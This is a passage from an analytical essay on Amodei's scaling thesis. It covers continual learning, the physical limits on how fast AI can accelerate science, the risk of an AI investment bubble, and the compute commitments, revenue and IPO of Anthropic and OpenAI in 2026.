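The alternative is to change the model's weights as it works. But training a model on something new can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions. Ordinary training reduced its score by 89%. Updating only the few memory slots most relevant to the new facts reduced it by 11%, and the model learned just as much. This is progress, but remembering facts is much easier than acquiring an editor's taste.

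Continual learning would also mean that the copies stop being identical. If a million copies each learn from a different job, the company has to store a million sets of changes or find a way to combine them. Combining them could be powerful, because every copy would gain from the experience of all the others, but it could also spread one copy's bad habit to the rest.

Patel is probably right about jobs that depend on months of unwritten experience. But Amodei's warning can be right even if no model can do every job. He told Patel that the national security dangers might all arrive without continual learning. Attacking software, for example, depends far more on skill than on knowing a particular boss's preferences.

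### What intelligence can't speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejected the idea that superior intelligence, such as a country of geniuses, would solve every problem within days, writing that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejected the idea that it would add very little because data or society would hold it back. Drawing on economics, he wanted people to ask how much extra intelligence helps with a given task, and what runs short when there is plenty of it. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, more pilots won't help.

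The first limit Amodei lists is the speed of the outside world. Cells take days to grow, animal experiments take months, and experiments often have to happen in sequence because each depends on the last. Data can also be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so tiny errors grow until prediction becomes impossible, and even an enormous increase in computing power would let an AI predict only slightly further ahead. People impose limits through laws and habits, which Amodei thinks have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

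A made-up example shows how much the slow steps matter. Suppose a new treatment takes 12 years to develop, with three years of thinking and planning and nine of experiments and trials. If AI makes the thinking and planning 100 times faster, the treatment still takes just over nine years. To finish in a tenth of the original time, researchers would have to cut the experiments and trials to little more than a year.

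Amodei nevertheless predicted that powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. His argument depends on doing many projects at once, rather than finishing each one ten times faster. He estimated that major discoveries such as CRISPR, which come about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thought a larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

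One reason he gave is that the same few scientists often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Another is that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He also noted that successful projects have often been small and poorly funded, so money wasn't the main thing missing.

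This is a reasonable argument, but the history could have other explanations. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and students, which makes another more likely. CRISPR may have looked obvious only after other researchers had worked out how it functions and sequencing had become cheap. If so, a genius in 1990 might have had the idea and still been unable to use it. Amodei himself was very skeptical that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

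He also expected trials to become faster. In his view, much of their slowness comes from drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and distinguishing such a small benefit from chance takes a very large study. A drug with twice the effect generally needs a quarter as many patients to show that it works. The Covid vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

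A strong effect doesn't help as much when the outcome takes years to appear. A treatment for aging might work from the first day, but showing that people live longer would take decades unless scientists found a reliable earlier sign. Amodei acknowledged that AI might double the human lifespan within his five to ten years without anyone knowing it yet.

Distribution also takes time after approval. As Amodei told Patel, it took a year and a half to get Covid vaccines to everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio after 50 years with a vaccine. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan go further in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organizations will determine how fast its effects arrive. They disagree with Amodei mainly about how quickly those changes can happen.

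Current work in biology fits this picture of fast computing and slower testing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that Claude sped up more than 30 programs for predicting and designing biological molecules by about four times in under four weeks. Anthropic then announced a protein design competition that includes laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs, since only an experiment can confirm a program's prediction that a protein will attach to its target.

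Amodei expects most of these limits to weaken. A country of geniuses could invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments, build better instruments to collect missing data, or help improve the trial system. How long this takes matters more than whether it happens, because his forecast is consistent with waiting a few years for experiments but not several decades.

The limits also affect some kinds of work much more than others. A country of geniuses could search the world's software for flaws without growing cells or recruiting patients, and it could test each attack in seconds. Repairing those flaws would take longer, because companies would have to check the repairs and install them on millions of machines. The dangers Amodei describes in his second essay could therefore arrive years before the cures in his first.

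## Can the thesis be right and AI still be a bubble?

AI can still be a bubble even if the big blob of compute thesis is right, because the thesis is only about what compute does for a model. In a bubble, investors pay far more for something than its future earnings can justify. Models could keep improving just as Amodei expects, and the companies paying for the data centers could still go bankrupt because their customers started spending two years too late.

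Something similar happened with the internet, whose use kept growing even as the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Several telecom companies went bankrupt after laying too much fiber-optic cable, but other firms later made good use of it. An AI crash would leave less usable equipment behind, because AI chips go out of date within several years, while cable lasts for decades.

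Amodei made the same distinction at The New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, where he was confident about the technology but worried that companies would misjudge when revenue would arrive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) summarizes his reasoning that a lab must order its chips and data centers long before it can tell what they will earn. If it buys too little, it loses customers to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, so it expects to do better about nine times in ten.

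In February 2026 he told Patel he had a hunch that the country of geniuses would exist within a year or two. He said the trillions in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later, though he was skeptical of five. An error of a few years can ruin a company that has signed a five-year contract for chips, even though it hardly matters to the question of whether scaling works.

### Ordering compute before the demand exists

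Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $10 billion at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the previous two years. At that rate, it would reach $100 billion by December and $1 trillion a year later. Data centers take a year or two to build, so a company that expected this growth to continue would have to order $1 trillion a year of compute almost immediately. Amodei estimated the total cost at $5 trillion, because the company would be committing to five years. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he told Patel, "no hedge on earth" could save the company.

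The $800 billion case is the mildest of his three examples. A company that had just grown eightfold in a year could probably borrow the missing $200 billion. In another, revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold and reaches $250 billion by the end of 2027, leaving a gap of $750 billion. In the third, the growth comes a year late, so revenue is $100 billion and the gap is $900 billion.

He also gave Patel a toy model of a healthy AI company. The company spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half of that compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and the other half for research and training, leaving a profit of $50 billion. Every dollar of compute used for customers therefore brings in three dollars. The table applies that ratio to other levels of demand, with the compute bill fixed in advance at $100 billion and all other costs left out.

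| Revenue | Compute used for customers | Compute left for research | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $20 billion | $80 billion | −$40 billion |
| $100 billion | $33 billion | $67 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | +$110 billion |

This explains his odd remark that AI companies profit when they have underestimated demand and lose money when they have overestimated it. The company in the bottom row is the most profitable but has the least compute for its next model. The company in the top row has plenty of compute for research and may train a better model, if it survives. It avoids a loss as long as demand is no more than a third below the forecast.

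A company can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. In another of Amodei's examples, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year earns $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes a profit of $2 billion over its life. But the company also spends $10 billion this year to train the next model, so it spends $7 billion more than it takes in.

Patel objected that labs have to keep training new models, because a lab that stopped would have perhaps two months of profit before a competitor's better model took away its margins. Amodei expected training costs to level off eventually, leaving three or four companies, as in cloud computing. Entry is so expensive that few newcomers would try, and a small number of firms selling somewhat different products don't usually compete their profits down to zero.

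That is plausible, but Patel pointed out that few technologies spread as fast as new AI methods do. If better methods let a single run of about $140 million produce a leading model, then the high cost of entry is mostly for earlier research, some of which a rival can copy. A slowdown in progress would make copying easier still, since the leading models would improve less while rivals caught up. Investors are therefore betting that scaling keeps working, as the thesis claims, and also that the companies doing it can keep the proceeds, which the thesis doesn't cover.

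### How large can the industry get?

Patel thought Anthropic's orders looked too small for someone who expected a country of geniuses within three years. Amodei answered with rough figures for the whole industry, worked out in his head. He guessed that the industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, that this would roughly triple each year, and that a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The last two columns follow from his numbers.

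| Year | Capacity | Cost per year | Electricity per year at full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 GW | $100–225 billion | 90–130 TWh |
| 2027 | 30–40 GW | $300–600 billion | 260–350 TWh |
| 2028 | about 100 GW | $1–1.5 trillion | 880 TWh |
| 2029 | about 300 GW | $3–4.5 trillion | 2,600 TWh |

His price is about right. If an H100 chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw about 1.4 kilowatts, a gigawatt can run roughly 700,000 of them. At $2 an hour each, they cost about $12.5 billion a year.

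The capacity figures are much harder to believe. The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that all the world's data centers, whether used for AI or not, consumed about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, and projected about 945 for 2030. Amodei's figure for 2029 is nearly three times that projection, and about 60% of what the United States uses in a year. The agency's projection may well be too low, since it predates the spending boom of 2026. But power stations, grid connections and large transformers often take years to build or deliver, and 2029 is only three years away. If capacity doubled every year instead of tripling, it would still expand enormously, to about 100 gigawatts in 2029.

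Chips are the other physical limit. Amodei's first reason for not ordering $10 trillion of compute was that "it can't be produced." China has abundant energy, but power alone isn't enough. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI sites has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips do less work with the same electricity.

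These limits are less tight for training a single model. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined power, chips, data and the delays in moving data between chips, and concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so such a run would be more than 2,000 times larger. It would cost about $280 billion at current prices, so a company would probably run out of money before electricity. Most of the hundreds of gigawatts in Amodei's forecast would go to serving customers and running experiments.

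Amodei conceded to Patel that compute can't keep growing at its current rate for long. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year, but he doesn't expect the economy to triple every year, so spending on compute must eventually stop growing faster than the economy. His figures imply that if spending tripled every year after 2029, it would reach $81 trillion to $122 trillion in 2032, compared with a world economy of roughly $120 trillion today. Even if the economy grew 20% a year, spending would overtake it by about 2034.

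Amodei also conceded that returns diminish. Patel asked why a lab that expected a country of geniuses wouldn't put all its spare money into research. Amodei replied that raising research from 50% to 70% of a $100 billion budget would give it only 1.4 times as much compute, and because returns are logarithmic, the extra $20 billion buys very little. The company might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers. Patel countered that even a small improvement to a genius could be worth a lot. Either could be right, because the answer depends on how much the extra ability can earn, which scaling laws don't predict.

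Both concessions are compatible with "no end to the rainbow" if Amodei meant that he sees no technical point at which more compute stops helping. But they rule out scaling at the present speed indefinitely. In the long-run equilibrium he described, labs spend roughly the same on each new model and progress comes from algorithmic improvements. This is awkward for his thesis, because after the early 2030s the industry would depend mainly on the kind of cleverness he says matters little.

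### Is slow adoption an excuse?

Revenue also depends on how quickly AI diffuses through the economy, though Patel dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse for weak models. He argued that hiring people is slow and risky because an employer can't be sure who is good and each newcomer has to learn everything from scratch. Copies of a tested model have neither problem and can share what they know. Employers still pay people more than $50 trillion a year in wages, so in his view companies should be rushing to switch if models could do the same work.

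Amodei answered that a large company can't move that fast even when the product works. Its leaders have to understand why they should spend $50 million on Claude Code, then explain the reason to managers two levels down, who have to plan how to give it to 3,000 developers. Even so, he said, big banks and drug companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt new technology. He didn't think even a country of geniuses would be an "infinitely compelling product", but it might let a company with hundreds of billions in revenue keep growing three- to tenfold a year, which no company has ever done.

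Amodei also rejected the view Patel was attacking. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI," he said, so he wasn't using diffusion to claim that the models could already do everything.

By late 2026 AI had spread widely but not deeply. A quarter of US businesses used it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), and the share was above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that in the third quarter 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37% in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026).

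Software companies have lawyers and security departments too, so paperwork can't be the whole reason that other industries lag behind them. Models are best at programming, and adoption is highest where there is the most programming to do, which supports Patel. The models' failures in Epoch AI's tests of office work also support him. The flat McKinsey figure could mean either that the models aren't good enough or that companies haven't yet reorganized around them. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings.

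Revenue comes late under either explanation, so the result for an investor is the same, but the implications for the thesis are very different. Slow paperwork is not evidence for or against scaling, but if models kept failing at ordinary jobs after several more large increases in compute, Amodei's belief that barriers dissolve would look much weaker.

Patel also asked why, if coding tools were so good, there was no flood of new software. He cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about its own productivity. That is weak evidence, since the developers in the study had also been sure they were faster. METR's later pilot, in which a newer model sped people up, is better evidence for his claim. But the benefit hadn't clearly reached the wider economy.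 The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

### Anthropic runs short of compute

After the FT interview, Anthropic's immediate problem was too much demand. Particle News reports that the company's annualized revenue rose from about $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it filed confidentially to go public on June 1. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion in January would have produced only about $26 billion by then. Because Anthropic had planned around a pessimistic scenario, it was bound to run short of compute, a risk Amodei had told Patel he accepted.

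Anthropic had already arranged for large amounts of capacity, but much of it was not yet available. The investment site inter.capital lists up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's chips, and about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's that Broadcom will supply between 2027 and 2031. To get capacity sooner, Anthropic turned to SpaceX, which also develops the competing Grok models. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use SpaceX's Colossus data centers, or up to $45 billion in all. Either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, which protects Anthropic if demand falls, but SpaceX could also withdraw the capacity when Anthropic still needs it.

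Anthropic disclosed its finances in October 2026, when it made its IPO filing public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, up 1,300%. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute to serve customers and $9.7 billion on compute for research and future models. Research therefore took about 80% of compute spending, compared with half in Amodei's toy model. Each dollar spent on compute to serve customers brought in almost $7, compared with $3 in the toy model, and each dollar spent on compute overall brought in about $1.35, compared with $1.50. Anthropic says it earns more than $2 for each dollar of computing infrastructure, so presumably it counts the cost differently.

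These figures also help to answer a common argument that AI is a bad business at any size. *The hidden threat in Anthropic's prospectus* (2026), a guest column in SiliconANGLE, argues that AI may have diseconomies of scale, meaning that each unit costs more to produce as the company grows. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and cloud companies cut their costs by buying cheap servers in bulk, but the column doubts that AI companies will benefit from scale in the same way. So far, Anthropic's costs have fallen relative to its revenue. Revenue grew fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers rose only 135%, so that cost fell from about 88 cents per dollar of revenue to about 15.

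Anthropic's revenue rose to $16.96 billion in the third quarter from $11.56 billion in the second, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from about 145% in the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because of $5 billion for compute bought on short-term contracts.

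Amodei's toy model predicts a profit when demand is higher than expected, because customers use the compute that would have gone to research. Anthropic's second quarter roughly fits this. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented extra capacity, and the profit disappeared. The model leaves out the option of renting more, which a company with a strong competitor will often have to take.

The slower growth doesn't mean that scaling has failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes it partly to customers' dislike of several Claude Opus models and the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter. On that account, customers were choosing between two improving products. Even at the third-quarter rate, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year. That is slightly less than the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company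 that had bought enough compute for tenfold growth, so a slowdown like this one could quickly have ruined such a company.

### $900 billion of promises

Anthropic has nevertheless promised to buy an extraordinary amount of compute. Its filing of October 26 put the total at up to $750 billion, according to Kahn. An amendment a week later raised it to $895.4 billion, and another on November 10 to $900.9 billion. The schedule in EconoTimes matters more than the total:

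| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is close to Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion. If revenue stayed flat for a year, the commitments would consume all of it and leave nothing for salaries. Between late 2027 and 2030, revenue would have to reach about $176 billion a year to keep the toy model's ratio of $1.50 in revenue for each dollar of compute. That is 2.6 times the current level, a large increase for most companies but a smaller one than Anthropic achieved from the first quarter of 2026 to the third.

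Anthropic's spending commitments are firmer than its revenue. Kahn reports that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud capacity whether or not it uses it, while many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June, customers had contracts for only about $10.8 billion of future work. Anthropic wrote in its list of risks that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments, and that it expects its growth rate to decline over time. Most of its business customers pay according to use and are free to stop, though they may still be less fickle than consumers, as Amodei had told Patel.

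About $214 billion of the $895 billion in commitments came from agreements that Anthropic can end or that depend on conditions not yet met, according to AdValorem. The total also excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in further compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Anthropic could survive a bad year. Mowshowitz estimates that it had $131 billion in October, and a November share sale raised roughly $79 billion more before fees. Together, these would cover nearly three years of compute at the first year's rate. But a long stretch of weak demand late in the decade would be very dangerous.

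### OpenAI and the fall in AI shares

OpenAI's finances are weaker. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026) puts its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, almost triple the year before, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its operating loss at $20.92 billion. Comparisons with Anthropic need some care because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full and OpenAI doesn't.

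OpenAI's revenue was flat during some of its greatest technical successes. In October and November its models solved famous problems in mathematics and computer science, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Very few customers need a proof about logic puzzles, so ability can rise quickly while sales stay flat. This is a reason to doubt that OpenAI's shares are worth their price, and perhaps that better models will soon be more useful, but it isn't evidence that compute has stopped improving the models.

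Investors had become nervous by then. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* attributed the November 5 fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction, rather than to a failed training run.

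Anthropic went public in the middle of this. It sold its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). That was about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The shares rose on their first day, November 19, and fell 8.5% the next day, according to Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO* (2026). By November 24 they were below the IPO price, and Duprey's *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value* (2026) lists rising interest rates and doubts about profits among the causes.

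They had recovered to $91.88 by December 4, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026), after rising 11% on a day when the Nasdaq fell. The one-third drop in November and the recovery in December reflect changing guesses about profits many years away, not changes in Claude's capabilities. At 22 times revenue, even a small change in those guesses moves the price a lot.

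The Bank of England worries that a fall could spread. In late November it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

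Anthropic's relationship with Amazon is circular, since Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Anthropic has promised to spend much of its money on Amazon's computers. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of mostly non-voting shares held primarily by "strategic business partners". If Anthropic's customers cut back, a partner like Amazon could lose on both its investment and its cloud sales. In good times, the same link makes demand for compute look more independent than it is.

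A crash could still slow AI down. Labs would find it harder to raise money, data centers would go unfinished, and the growth in compute would stall. If progress then slowed, that wouldn't refute the thesis, because compute is one of the ingredients it says progress needs. The boom in AI shares didn't prove the thesis either.

### Does Amodei buy as if he believes it?

Amodei has a commercial interest in the thesis, so it is useful to compare what he says with how much compute he orders, since ordering compute costs much more than talking about it.

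Anthropic's spending plans looked cautious in February. The company reportedly planned at least 10 gigawatts over the next few years, while OpenAI had announced partnerships for more than 30, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's $50 billion plan for US infrastructure with the $200 billion that Amazon alone intended to spend in 2026. Amodei complained that some competitors hadn't "written down the spreadsheet" and were spending because it sounded cool, but he also insisted that Anthropic was buying an amount comparable to the biggest players.

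Patel thought this caution suited someone who expected revenue to take ten years to reach the trillions. Amodei disagreed. In his slowest plausible scenario, the "country of geniuses" arrives in 2028, when the industry's revenue is in the low hundreds of billions, and revenue reaches the trillions by 2030. Anthropic's commitments for 2028 to 2030 look small by comparison, at about $117 billion a year, which would support perhaps $176 billion a year in revenue at the toy model's ratio. Anthropic can still order more compute for those years, and Mowshowitz expects it will have to, but the contracts it has already signed don't depend on Amodei's forecast coming true.

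Amodei's caution about buying compute therefore shows that he takes the risk of late revenue seriously. It is weak evidence about his confidence in scaling, because a company without Amazon's profits would have to be careful even if its chief executive had no technical doubts. $900 billion is also cautious only compared with the rest of the industry. By November, Anthropic needed years of rapid growth, which gave Amodei a stronger reason than he had in April to keep telling investors that scaling will continue to work.
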